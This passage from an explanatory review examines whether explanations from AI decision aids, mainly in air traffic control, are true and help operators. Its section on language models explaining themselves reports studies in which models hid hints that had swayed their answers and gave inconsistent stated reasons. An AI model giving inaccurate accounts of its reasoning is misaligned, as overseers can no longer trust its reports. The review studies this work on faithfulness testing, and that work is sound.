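Evidence can also mislead. In a smaller follow-up, Le and colleagues asked people to explain their choices. For one house, all the evidence pointed to a medium price, and everyone who saw it chose medium, but the correct answer was high.

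A later experiment found no benefit from offering people evidence for and against. In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, Kornowicz (2024) asked 375 people to estimate the chance that a person earned more than the median income. Those who could open the evidence took 52 seconds per case, compared with 41 for those who saw only a recommendation. The evidence group's estimates were the least accurate on average, though the differences between groups could easily have been due to chance. Only 57 of the 91 people in the evidence group opened it in every round.

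Kornowicz's participants had to click to see the evidence, while Le and colleagues displayed it automatically. That could explain some of the difference, but the tasks and programs also differed.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, looked for an effect that accuracy scores might miss. They gave 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present. They measured how much evidence each person needed before saying yes, using a standard formula:

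c = −½ [ Z(H) + Z(F) ]

H is the share of real themes the person detected and F is the share of false ones they accepted. Z converts each share into a position on the normal distribution. A lower c means the person says yes on weaker evidence.

Accuracy was about the same in every group. Compared with having no AI, a recommendation lowered c by 0.19, and a recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. People who explored evidence without a recommendation showed no significant change in c, but they took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for those who saw only a recommendation. Knowing more about this kind of puzzle did not prevent the drop in c, although none of the participants were professionals like controllers.

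Benk and Miller treat a stable threshold as desirable for human oversight, but a lower threshold is sometimes appropriate. A controller should accept a conflict warning on fairly weak evidence, because missing a real conflict is much worse than an unnecessary turn. The danger is that an aid may move the threshold without anyone deciding where it should be.

### Stating what the action is for

Other researchers keep the recommendation and add its immediate purpose. Das and colleagues tested this with 105 people recruited online, who played a game about running a restaurant kitchen. An aid suggested the next step, and in some groups about 15% of its suggestions were deliberately poor.

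One version was only "Chop the tomato." Another listed all the meals that might need the tomato. The third gave the subgoal, the meal the step was for: "Chop the tomato for the salad meal."

People followed good suggestions at similarly high rates with all three versions. Those who saw the subgoal avoided more of the bad suggestions, but the improvement was statistically significant in only one of two games. In a final game without the aid, people who had seen subgoals also had the lowest costs from late meals. That is promising for operators who may have to take over, but each group had only 15 people and none worked in a control room.

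Naming the meal probably made the errors easier to see because the researchers had created them by replacing a step needed for one meal with a step for a later meal. "Turn B to pass behind A" could reveal a similar mistake if B were already safely clear of A and a different aircraft needed attention, but it would not reveal that the aid had calculated the turn using the wrong wind.

### Correcting the aid

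Prescription, in Degas and colleagues' original sense, means correcting an error made by the AI. To do this, the system has to detect that something is wrong, find the cause, choose a remedy and confirm that it worked.

Suppose the aid has B's current position, but its position for A is a minute old. It calculates that A is 88 miles from the crossing instead of 80, and wrongly predicts that B will get there first. A controller who checks its predicted gap of 2.83 miles will still find it correct, because one aircraft is still 4 miles further from the crossing than the other.

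The aid might then advise speeding B up by 20 knots, calculating that B would pass 5.31 miles ahead of A. With A's real position, the aircraft would pass only 0.46 miles apart. If the justification included "B crosses first", the controller could see from the radar that this was wrong. A separate monitor with its own radar data could also recalculate the gap, block the advisory, and trace the problem to the old position. Updating the position and recalculating the advice would fix the problem.

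A fault inside a learned network is harder to correct. A monitor might show that a turn is unsafe without revealing why the network recommended it. Engineers would have to gather suitable examples, retrain the network and check that the change had not made the network's other advice worse. Until then, the controller could only stop using the aid.

Few existing systems attempt this kind of correction, as the mainly descriptive methods in Degas and colleagues' review suggest. MAHALO's controllers could change a bad advisory, and the restaurant aid made a new plan when a player ignored its suggestion, but neither response fixed what had caused the bad suggestion. Le and colleagues mention an older prototype, EluciDebug, that showed which words had influenced how a program sorted email. An email filter is much easier to debug than an air traffic aid because the user can read the message and see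 where it belongs.

Operators who reject bad advice also need to find a good alternative. In a puzzle experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), an error counted as recovered only if the person rejected the AI's wrong answer and found the right one. A controller who refuses to speed B up avoids a gap of 0.46 miles, but A and B will still pass 2.83 miles apart unless the controller finds another solution in time.

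## How can anyone tell whether an explanation is true of the system?

A controller can confirm on the radar screen that aircraft A and B are heading for a conflict, but not that the aid advised a turn because of it. If the aid's network has only learned to turn any aircraft on B's route, "conflict with A" describes the traffic correctly but doesn't explain the network's advice. Someone has to experiment on the aid to detect this. Researchers have several ways to do so, but each can accept a false explanation or reject a true one.

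### Removing the supposed cause

The most direct test is to remove whatever the explanation names and run the aid again. If A is the reason for the turn, deleting A from the traffic should cancel the advisory. The network that advises a turn for everything on B's route would still advise it, so its explanation would fail the test.

To test importance scores, engineers remove the highest-scoring inputs and measure how much the output changes or the accuracy drops. The explanation passes if this has a clearly larger effect than removing the same number of inputs at random.

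A true explanation can fail this test if the turn has two causes. Suppose B is in conflict with both A and a third aircraft, C. Deleting A changes nothing, because the conflict with C still requires the turn. Engineers would have to delete both, and in busy traffic there are many combinations to try.

A passing result is also easy to misread, according to *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026). Suppose an aid estimates the airspeed that B's pilot has chosen. B flies at 480 knots into a 30-knot headwind, so the radar shows 450 and the aid adds 30. Without the wind as an input, the estimate would be 30 knots too low, so an explanation that marks the wind as important passes the test. But if pilots choose their airspeed regardless of the wind, the wind by itself is no evidence of what they chose.

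Statisticians call such an input a suppressor, because it helps only by cancelling noise in another input. The explanation is true of the aid, which uses the wind, but it would mislead a controller who took it to mean that the wind had affected the pilot's choice. Haufe and colleagues report that SHAP, LIME, gradients and counterfactual explanations all assign importance to suppressors. Readable models have the same problem, since even the best linear formula may need a weight for the wind.

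### Scrambling the weights

Another test replaces the network's trained weights with random numbers and produces the explanation again for the same input. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so its explanation should look very different. If the two explanations are nearly the same, the explanation fails the test, because it can't depend on what the network learned.

This test can be hard to pass. Haufe and colleagues note that explanations of image models often resemble the output of a simple edge detector, a program that traces the outlines in any picture. The test would also be useful for the bar charts that Mehmeti and colleagues made for their no-fly zone system. If scrambled networks also produced tall bars as the aircraft passed the zone, the bars would be no evidence that the system was prioritizing safety.

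Passing proves very little, however. A program that printed the sum of all the weights would pass, because the sum changes when the weights do.

### Checking stability

To test stability, engineers change the input by an amount too small to matter, such as the normal error in a radar position, and check that the explanation stays nearly the same whenever the output does. Passing this test does not show that an explanation is true, since a screen that always read "conflict" would get a perfect score. A true explanation should sometimes change abruptly. If the aid acts only on gaps under 5 miles, its explanations should differ at 4.99 and 5.01 miles.

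Researchers also check whether explanations stay the same when they retrain the network from a different random start. *Signal or noise?* reports such a comparison for networks that classify electrocardiograms. All performed well, but the correlation between their importance maps averaged only 0.52. Even for recognising a normal heart rhythm, which should depend on just a few parts of the trace, it was 0.57.

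Different importance maps for two similarly accurate networks cast doubt on the maps but don't prove them false. *Achieving descriptive accuracy in explanations via argumentation* describes a rule, proposed by Sundararajan and colleagues, that two networks must get the same importance scores if they give the same output for every possible input. Similarly accurate networks can still give different outputs for many inputs, so each map may be true of its own network. Engineers therefore need to test an air traffic aid's explanations again after every retraining.

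### Planting a known cause

Real data can't show whether an explanation is right, because nobody knows what the network learned from them. Researchers therefore create data in which they know which features determine the correct answer. Haufe and colleagues describe a study that added artificial lesions to real brain scans and trained networks to classify them. An explanation passes if it marks the lesions and nothing else.

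Engineers could do the same with simulated traffic by deliberately training a faulty aid. They would put nearly every conflict in the training data on B's route, so the aid could score well by turning all traffic on that route. They would then show its explanations to colleagues who didn't know about the fault. An explanation method that still gave "conflict with A" as the reason would fail the test.

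However, the network may not learn exactly what the researchers intended. *Elucidating linear programs by neural encodings* describes a network that judged whether a proposed solution met a set of constraints. The correct answer jumps from no to yes at a boundary and is constant everywhere else, so in theory an explanation based on small changes to the inputs should give them no credit. The network had learned a smooth slope instead of the jump, so some inputs did get credit, which was correct for the network but not for the problem.

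A safer approach is to write the model by hand, so that its rule is certain. Sundararajan and colleagues also require that, in this case, any input the model ignores get a score of exactly zero. A method that finds planted causes may still fail to find real ones, which may be much less tidy.

### Predicting what the system will do

An explanation that is true of the aid should help someone predict the aid's behaviour. To test this, an engineer sees one advisory, then a slightly different situation, such as B flying 2,000 feet higher, and predicts whether the aid would still advise the turn. The engineer makes some predictions with the explanation and some without, and running the aid shows which were right.

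Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turn the difference into a score:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the engineer predicts 80% of cases correctly without the explanation and 86% with it, the gain is 0.06 / 0.20, or 0.30, which means the explanation removed 30% of the errors. A gain of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no help, and a negative gain means the explanation made predictions worse.

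This test comes closest to what an operator needs, but its result depends heavily on which situations the engineers try. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports that different ways of changing the questions altered both the difficulty of the task and the measured benefit. If the changes are too small, the aid always gives the same advice and nobody needs an explanation to predict it.

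### Why importance scores may not answer "what if?"

Some failures are built into the method. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied what people can infer from importance scores about how a model responds to a change in one input. Their theorem has four conditions:

- **Completeness:** The scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a baseline, such as past traffic.
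- **Linearity:** If the output is just a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then each input gets the score that its own function would get alone.
- **A wide baseline:** Some of the baseline cases lie outside the range of changes that the user is asking about.
- **A flexible model:** The type of model can combine any behaviour inside that range with simple bent lines outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size can.

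SHAP, which divides the credit by Shapley values, meets the first two conditions. So does a similar method called Integrated Gradients.

The problem can be seen in three hypothetical aids that each estimate the risk of a conflict from aircraft B's speed alone. In the baseline traffic, half the aircraft fly at 420 knots and half at 540. Because speed is the only input, completeness requires its score to equal the current risk minus the average risk across the baseline traffic.

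| B's speed | Risk from aid 1 | Risk from aid 2 | Risk from aid 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 420 knots | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| 470 knots | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 480 knots (now) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 490 knots | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 540 knots | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Importance of speed | +0.30 | +0.30 | −0.20 |

If B slows by 10 knots, aid 1's risk estimate falls and aid 2's rises, but the controller would see the same bar for both. Aid 3 responds to a 10-knot change exactly as aid 1 does, but its bar points the opposite way. The bars depend on traffic at 420 and 540 knots, which is irrelevant to the controller's question.

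Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this is always possible. For any behaviour near the current input and any score, some model has both. Suppose an engineer uses the score to decide whether risk rises or falls with speed. Let specificity be the engineer's lowest chance of being right among all models where it rises, and sensitivity the lowest chance among all models where it falls. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

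An engineer who ignored the score and tossed a coin would get 0.5 for each, so the score does not guarantee better results than chance.

This is a worst-case result, and networks trained in practice might be better behaved. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They tested whether explanation methods could tell if raising an input would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME, which use only the model's behaviour near the current input, sometimes did much better on tabular data but not on images, and nothing indicated in advance where they would work.

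*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) gives a separate impossibility result showing that scores for individual inputs fail even for very simple functions when the inputs are correlated. It suggests scoring groups of inputs instead. For B, that might mean one score for its speed and arrival time together.

Engineers can still answer many local questions despite the theorem. The scores are reliable if the model is linear, and the gradient gives the right answer for a tiny change. For larger changes, engineers can run the model on the changed input. A single run at 470 knots would distinguish aid 1 from aid 2.

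Checking that an input has no effect takes more runs, because a response could hide between the values tried. For one input, Bilodeau and colleagues give the chance of finding a response as

1 − (1 − 2ε / Lδ)ⁿ

where n is the number of random runs, δ is the range of change, ε is the smallest response that matters, and L is the steepest slope the output can have. With a 5% change, a 1% response and a slope of at most 1, five runs give a 92% chance. For ten inputs changing together, roughly 20,000 runs give over 90%. For a network as small as Mehmeti and colleagues', 20,000 runs would need some 360 million multiplications, which a laptop can do in seconds. The limit on slope does matter, though. An advisory switches on abruptly, so engineers should test the risk score behind it.

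### How long a completely faithful explanation must be

In *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, Suzuki and Wang (2026) prove a limit that applies to every kind of explanation. They call it a quadrilemma because four conditions can't all hold: the AI works in a complex environment, it performs well, people can understand its explanation, and the explanation is completely faithful.

They define "completely faithful" very strictly. A fixed program must be able to read the explanation and work out the probability of every output, to any precision. They don't try to define what people can understand. They use length instead, on the grounds that nobody can understand an explanation too long to read, and measure it in characters. For one input x with the right answer y, they prove that

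−log Q(y|x) + L·|e| + 2 log(L·|e| + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c

Here Q(y|x) is the probability that the AI gives the right answer, |e| is the number of characters in the explanation, and L is the number of bits per character (7 for plain English text). C(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that produces y from x, and c is a constant.

Anyone with the explanation can recompute the AI's probabilities. If the AI gives the right answer a probability of one in eight, three more bits are enough to pick it out. The explanation and those bits together describe the right answer completely, so their combined length can't be less than that of its shortest complete description. Suppose that description takes 10,000 bits, but with the AI's probabilities, only 1,000 bits are needed to pick out the answer. Ignoring the additive constant, the explanation must then be at least 9,000 bits long, or about 1,280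 characters.

A full list of a network's weights is a completely faithful explanation, but it can be too long to read. Suzuki and Wang estimate that a person reading nonstop gets through about 4 billion bits a year. At that rate, reading the weights of a small language model, with 7 billion weights of 4 bits each, would take seven years. Reading the no-fly zone network's weights, at 32 bits each, would take about an hour and a quarter. The reader still wouldn't know why the aircraft turned left, so a short explanation isn't always one that people can understand.

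The limit formally applies when a controller asks about one decision, because the inequality covers explanations of single outputs. But it barely constrains explanations of a narrow aid. Picking one advisory from 1,000 takes 10 bits, less than two characters of text, so the shortest recipe can't be much longer than that. If the aid always advises "turn B right 20 degrees" in a given situation, that advice is itself a completely faithful explanation by this definition. A program can work out the output from it, even though it contains no reason for the turn.

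The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a short, true answer to the controller or a short, true account of the whole aid, but it doesn't guarantee either. Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that the problem disappears where a short program gets the right answers, as the closest-approach formula does for two aircraft in still air. They also ignore how long a program takes to run, so "try every plan and keep the best" counts as a short program even if it would take centuries in a busy sector.

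They advise explaining only the parts of an AI's behaviour that matter for its use. That is sensible, but the theorem covers only completely faithful explanations, and they leave partly faithful ones to future work.

### When a language model explains itself

Language models can produce explanations of their own answers on request and can write out their reasoning before answering. If a model only puts a decision aid's logged reasons into sentences, its explanation can be checked against the log. If the model itself gives the advice, researchers have to test its explanation by experiment.

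One way to test an explanation is to plant a hint. The model answers a multiple-choice question, then answers it again with a hint added, such as a remark that the user favours option C. If the answer switches to C, the hint probably caused the change, and an accurate account of the model's reasoning should mention it. In a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

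In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test on 12 reasoning models whose weights are public, using 498 questions and six types of hint. The rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. It was lowest for hints that appealed to consistency (35.5%) and hints about what the user believed (53.9%). A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' working notes but only 28.6% of their final answers. That gap is worrying for a control room, where an operator short of time would read only the final answer.

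The exact rates are uncertain because they depend on what counts as an acknowledgement. Young had three automatic methods judge the same 10,276 cases, and their overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints about the user's belief, some of the methods agreed barely more often than they would by chance.

Researchers can also delete one step of the written reasoning and see whether the answer changes. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports results of this test for 16 models. In general-purpose models, fewer than 18% of steps were necessary. For o4-mini, an OpenAI model trained to reason, 74% to 88% of steps were necessary on five of six tasks, but 24% were on medical questions. A model may have two good routes to an answer, so an unnecessary step isn't always false. But if almost every step can be deleted without changing the answer, the text probably doesn't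 describe how the model reached it.

In a third experiment, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, 2026) had ten models classify short texts and then asked them for counterfactuals, which are versions of the texts edited just enough to change the model's answer. The explanation passes if the model changes its answer when given the edited text. Each doubling in model size added about 12 percentage points to the success rate.

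When the researchers told the models to identify the key evidence first, the edits became smaller and closer to what human annotators had marked, but changed the answer less often. The explanations were therefore more plausible but less faithful. An expert panel that judged a decision aid's explanations by how sensible they looked might well choose the less faithful version.

Some researchers think such tests are irrelevant. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that the text a model produces to explain its own answer isn't an explanation. When someone asks a model why it gave an answer, the model runs again and predicts more text. It has no access to a record of the weights and internal values that produced the first answer, so the new text can't report them. Sarkar thinks asking for the answer and the explanation together makes no difference. He calls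 such texts "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they are meant to describe.

Lawyers in New York filed a brief citing fake cases generated by ChatGPT. They had tried to check one by asking ChatGPT, and the answer was that the case was real and appeared in legal databases.

The best reply comes from Mayne and colleagues, who applied their prediction test to 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. They used 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients who differed in one or two facts, and had five other models make the predictions. Explanations reduced prediction errors for every model tested, by between 11% and 37%. They also helped more than explanations written by a different model that had given the same answer, even when that model was stronger. This suggests that a model's explanation of its own answer contains some information that other models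 lack.

But between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the next case wrong. In one case, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women were swapped, it chose to swerve.

Sarkar is right that nothing in the way a model works guarantees that its account of its own process is true. His stronger claim, that the account can't reflect the process at all, is hard to reconcile with Mayne and colleagues' results or with the steps that o4-mini needed. He also treats SHAP and LIME as real explanations because software computes them from the model, but Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem shows that this doesn't make SHAP reliable for the questions people ask.

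Even a gain of 37% leaves most of the errors in place, and none of these experiments involved control room work. For now, an operator should treat a language model's reasons as claims to check. Sarkar suggests presenting the reasons as arguments for and against an answer, with a notice that they don't explain how the model reached it.

### What staff can check in a control room

Claims about the current traffic are the easiest to check. The controller can see whether B will reach the crossing after A, and a separate program can recalculate the gap of 2.83 miles. Software can also test the claimed reason before displaying it, by deleting A and running the aid again. It would show "because of A" only if the advisory disappeared. If the advisory remained, the screen could show the turn without a reason, which is less helpful but not false.

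Logs allow a fuller check afterwards. The aid has to record its inputs, its software version, any random numbers it used, and the score it gave each option it compared. Engineers can then rerun it and confirm that every figure matches. For a planner with written rules, this also verifies the reasons, because the planner chose by comparing those scores. For a trained network, it verifies only that these inputs led to this output. A perfect match also doesn't show that the inputs were right. If the aid had used a position for A that was a minute old, the second run would repeat the mistake.

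A controller can check a forecast when the predicted time arrives, and sometimes that is early enough to help. Suppose the controller tells B to slow by 20 knots straight away. The aid should predict that B will be 61 miles from the crossing in three minutes. If the radar then shows 60 miles, B hasn't slowed, and the controller still has almost seven minutes before the aircraft get too close.

Over a longer period, engineers can count the misses. If an aid makes 200 forecasts in a day with 95% ranges, about 10 results should fall outside them. Twenty would be more than three standard deviations above that, too many to put down to chance unless a single cause, such as an unexpected wind, had upset many forecasts at once. Engineers can test forecasts for the options that controllers turned down only in a simulator, because those options were never carried out.

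## Do explanations help operators decide better?

An explanation can describe the aid accurately without making the controller any better at judging its advice. Researchers have to run trials with operators to find out whether explanations help, and the answer depends heavily on what the trials measure.

### What a trial should measure

The most important measure is decision quality, meaning whether the operator chose a safe and reasonably efficient action. Researchers can score this by simulating the chosen action and measuring how close the aircraft come to each other. They can also time the decision and estimate workload, either by asking the operator or by measuring signals such as brain activity.

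Situation awareness is harder to measure because operators who have missed an aircraft don't know they missed it, so asking them how aware they felt tells us little. A better method is to pause the simulation, blank the screen and ask them where a particular aircraft will be in five minutes.

Appropriate reliance means accepting the aid's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. A trial can measure this only if some of the advice is wrong and the researchers know which.

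Bhaskara's *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* separately reviews effects on performance, response time, situation awareness, usability and workload. Many trials also measure whether people like or trust the system, which takes only a short questionnaire. But an operator can like a display that hides a problem, and more trust is an improvement only if the aid is trustworthy.

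A hypothetical example shows how far these measures can diverge. Suppose an aid gives 100 advisories, 80 of them correct, and operators judge them first without explanations and then with explanations.

| Response | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Accept a right advisory | 70 | 76 |
| Reject a right advisory | 10 | 4 |
| Accept a wrong advisory | 8 | 14 |
| Reject a wrong advisory | 12 | 6 |
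| Total accepted | 78 | 90 |
| Total right responses | 82 | 82 |

Operators accept six more right advisories and six more wrong ones, so the number of right responses doesn't change. The result would still look like a success in a trial that measured only acceptances. Someone who accepted every advisory without looking would get 80 right.

Acceptance depends both on how willing operators are to say yes and on how well they can tell right advice from wrong. The threshold c, which Benk and Miller measured in their word puzzles, captures the willingness. The usual measure of the ability is

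d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

where H and F are now the shares of right and wrong advisories that operators accept, and Z works as it did in the formula for c. Without explanations, H is 0.875 and F is 0.40, so d′ is 1.40. With explanations, H is 0.95 and F is 0.70, so d′ is 1.12. The threshold c falls from −0.45 to −1.08. In this case, the explanations made operators much readier to accept advice and somewhat worse at judging it.

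The two kinds of error also differ in severity. If rejecting a correct advisory does 1 unit of harm and accepting a wrong one does k units, the total harm is 10 + 8k without explanations and 4 + 14k with them. The totals are equal when k is 1, and explanations increase the total harm when k is higher. In air traffic control, k is probably far above 1, because a controller who rejects good advice usually has some extra work, while one who follows bad advice may bring two aircraft too close together.

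A more reliable aid would make the explanations look better. If 95 of the 100 advisories were right and operators accepted right and wrong ones at the same rates as before, they would respond correctly to about 92 with explanations and 86 without. But explanations would still raise the average number of wrong advisories accepted, from 2 to 3.5.

### Three displays for the same advice

The European project ARTIMATION compared explanations in a trial with controllers at ENAC, the French civil aviation school in Toulouse. The project ran its tests from July to October 2022, according to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*. Hurter and colleagues published the main results in 2024.

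The aid was the conflict-resolving program described earlier. It uses a genetic algorithm, a method that imitates natural selection. Each candidate solution is a set of flight paths for all the aircraft in conflict. The program repeatedly alters and recombines the candidates, scores them, and keeps mostly the best, along with some weaker ones so that it explores more possibilities.

The simplest display, called the black box, showed only the winning solution. It marked the new paths, the orders to give and their sequence, and the smallest distance between the aircraft.

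The heat map also showed the solutions that the program had explored. The software blurred each candidate path and added the paths together, producing green areas for good route changes and red areas for bad ones. Controllers could see how far they could turn an aircraft, and how long they could delay the turn, before its path entered a red area.

The heat map needs careful reading, however. Because each candidate changes several aircraft at once, an aircraft may be safe in a green area only if another one also turns. Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2026) explain in *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* that this happens where green and red overlap. An area with no colour isn't necessarily unsafe, because the program may have hardly explored it.

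The third display, the storyboard, showed the solution as a series of pictures, one order after another. It could also include the less efficient alternative and the "limit solution" for a late start, described earlier.

The trial had 21 participants, 11 experts and 10 students. The experts had an average age of 41. Most were instructors, and the rest were former controllers who had moved into research or training. The students were about to leave for their first control centres. The paper's abstract instead gives 10 experts and 11 students.

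Each scenario began with a 45-second video of the traffic. Participants then saw one of the displays for up to 60 seconds, and could move on after 30. Then they drew the solution they would use and answered questions. They used each display in three scenarios, the first a warm-up, and the researchers varied the order of the displays.

| Participants' ratings | Result |
|---|---|
| Understanding the solution | Black box above storyboard (p = 0.030) |
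| Acceptability | Black box above heat map (p = 0.033) and storyboard (p < 0.001) |
| Usability | Black box above storyboard (p = 0.049) |
| Confidence when using the tool | No significant difference between displays |

In interviews afterwards, all 11 experts preferred the black box. They found it easier to understand and quicker to act on. Six of the students also preferred it for future use, while three chose the heat map and one chose the storyboard. Students who liked the heat map said it let them work out their own solution.

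The researchers also used scalp electrodes to compare brain activity at the front right and front left of the head, which some psychologists interpret as a sign of whether a person is drawn towards something or away from it. On this measure, students scored highest with the heat map, and experts scored higher with the storyboard than with the black box. Hurter and colleagues suggest that the experts' immediate reaction to the storyboard was better than their considered opinion. That is possible, but none of these differences reached the usual standard of significance (p-values from 0.07 to 0.1), so they could easily be due to chance.

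### What the trial can't show

The trial is good evidence of what controllers preferred after a short introduction, but much weaker evidence of how well they made decisions. The researchers could have scored the participants' drawings by running them through a simulator, but the paper reports no such scores. It also doesn't mention any deliberately wrong advisories, so readers can't tell which display would have helped people reject one.

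The trial was probably too small to answer that question anyway. With 21 people and two analysed scenarios per display, there were 42 responses for each. If one advisory in five had been wrong, only about eight of those responses would have been to wrong advice.

Every display also included an advisory. On Chen and colleagues' three-level scale of transparency, even the black-box display showed the proposed action and part of its expected outcome, the smallest distance. The trial therefore tested the effect of adding information to a fairly informative display, not whether controllers do better with an aid than without one.

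Participants handled one conflict at a time, with no other traffic to manage, and had little practice with the new displays. The experts may have preferred the black box partly because it resembled the tools they already used. Hurter and colleagues acknowledge this and say that a short training session would do little to correct it.

Nearly all the averages in the paper's tables are whole numbers divided by nine, which suggests that they come from nine people, not 21. A 2022 report by Hurter and colleagues covered an earlier test of the same displays with nine controllers. The tables may be left over from that test, in which case they don't match the statistical tests in the text.

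The paper's conclusion also claims more than its results support. It lists improved trust and performance among the positive outcomes, but trust didn't differ between the displays and the only evidence on performance was participants' own opinion. The official CORDIS summary more cautiously describes the outcome as "partial trust".

### A second analysis with the opposite result

Cartocci and colleagues went back to the 21 participants and compared only the black box and the heat map. They estimated mental workload from the brain recordings with the formula

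workload = theta activity at the front of the head / alpha activity at the back

where theta and alpha are slower and faster brain rhythms. Theta tends to rise with mental effort and alpha to fall, so a higher ratio suggests harder work. The ratio was lower with the heat map (p = 0.034), for experts and students alike.

This challenges the view that more information always means more work. A heat map may save a controller from imagining each possible turn. But lower effort isn't necessarily good, because a controller who glances at a green area and stops thinking also makes less effort. Only the quality of the decisions could show which had happened, and Cartocci and colleagues acknowledge that they had no data on speed, accuracy or errors.

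They also report that participants were more willing to use the aid with the heat map (p = 0.048). They measured this by participants' agreement with two statements, one about wanting to use the tool in future and one about liking its interface. The 2024 paper used the same two statements to measure acceptability, and in that study the black box scored higher.

The two results can't both be right for the same people and the same answers. The statistical test in the 2026 paper shows that the ratings differed but not which display scored higher, so someone may have misread the direction. The 2026 paper itself reports that the experts said in interviews that they preferred the black box, which supports the 2024 version. The two papers also describe the procedure differently, with three scenarios per display in one and two in the other. The project has put its data in a public archive, so other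 researchers could check which result is correct. Until then, the claim that heat maps make controllers more willing to use an aid is best set aside.

### How much to explain, and when

Another European project, TAPAS, studied when operators want explanations and how detailed those explanations should be. In *Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain*, Valle, Lema and colleagues describe two three-day simulations with Spanish operational staff. One dealt with planning traffic the day before, and the other with resolving conflicts as they arose.

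In the planning simulation, a learned system looked for places where too many flights would enter the same airspace, and delayed some of them on the ground. It treated each flight as a separate decision-maker that could add up to 10 minutes of delay at each step. A decision tree copied the system's choices and provided the explanations, like the surrogates described earlier. A second screen showed the reasons for delaying a particular flight, the arguments for the alternative, and how the whole solution developed.

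The planners found most of this information appropriate but said there was too much of it. They didn't need to see every step of the calculation during operations, though they thought it could help with training and certification. The system explained its decisions flight by flight, but the planners work by area of airspace and wanted to know the effect on each area. They also wanted totals, such as how much delay a solution would save.

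The operators were willing to let the system act by itself with few explanations, as long as it proved effective. They already use a program called CASA, which allocates delays automatically. They can't see how it works, but they trust it because it solves the problem.

In the conflict simulation, the developers left out any explanation of how the system reached its decisions. A table showed which aircraft were in conflict, when they would be closest, how close they would come, and a ranked list of possible actions. Controllers said this was enough, and that they would keep only the flight names, time to the conflict, smallest distance, best solution, and the point where the aircraft should return to its route. They preferred to see one solution first, with the option of asking for others.

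The controllers tended to accept solutions they disagreed with if those solutions resolved the conflict. That can be sensible, since two different turns may both be safe. But it means a high acceptance rate wouldn't show that they thought the advice was good.

The researchers also made the system malfunction while it was acting by itself and the controllers were only monitoring. The controllers noticed and took over in every run. This result is more relevant to safety than any questionnaire, but Valle and colleagues don't report how many runs or controllers there were. Valle and colleagues had expected the result because the participants were well trained. People are also likely to be more alert during a three-day test than after a year without a malfunction. The controllers worried that long periods of monitoring would make them lose the skills they would need to take over.

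CORDIS's *Explainable AI for increased trust in air traffic management software* concludes that users wanted to see the effect of a proposed solution more than they wanted an explanation of it. It also quotes the project's coordinator as saying that feedback showed "impressive user acceptance", but gives no acceptance figures.

### What controllers say they need

In *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?*, Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues (2025) started with the needs of air traffic control officers (ATCOs) rather than a finished display. They interviewed eight licensed controllers from four countries for two to three and a half hours each. The controllers imagined that, during a busy period, an aid had proposed turning one aircraft and changing another's level. They then said whether they would need an explanation for each of 11 goals.

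| Goal | Controllers who said they needed an explanation |
|---|---|
| Writing a report afterwards | 8 of 8 |
| Justifying a decision to a supervisor | 7 of 8 |
| Learning from the aid | 6 of 8 |
| Finding out why two similar conflicts got different advice | 6 of 8 |
| Resolving a disagreement with the aid | 4 of 8 |

Seven of the eight participants didn't need an explanation when they already agreed with the aid, and the other wanted one only on request. Five also saw no use for an explanation when they were unsure whether to trust a new aid. One said distrust would make any explanation seem suspect. This casts some doubt on the common idea that explanations build trust, because people who distrust an aid may be the least willing to consider its explanations.

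The controllers also ranked the goals by importance, and making sure that advice was safe came first. Writing reports and justifying decisions to supervisors came last, even though almost all the controllers wanted explanations for these tasks. The differences in ranking weren't statistically significant in such a small group (p = 0.098), but they suggest that demand for explanations is a poor guide to where explanations matter for safety.

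For live traffic, the controllers suggested a "Why?" button, highlights on the relevant aircraft, and messages of a few keywords. Afterwards, they would want more detail, alongside a replay of the radar picture. All of them said explanations had been very important in their training.

These are opinions about an aid that didn't exist, so they can't show whether explanations would improve anyone's decisions. But they help explain a complaint from another part of ARTIMATION, which used SHAP, LIME and a similar method to explain predicted take-off delays. According to Fennedy and colleagues, controllers preferred one of the three but criticised all three for not making clear why the chosen factors mattered operationally.

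### Better results at sea

Research outside air traffic control is more favourable to transparency. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024) asked 34 ship's navigators to interpret information from an autonomous system that avoids collisions and groundings. In the thesis *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, van de Merwe reports that in this kind of work, transparency affected situation awareness and task performance but not mental workload, and concludes that people who supervise autonomous systems should be able to see the reasoning behind the systems' decisions.

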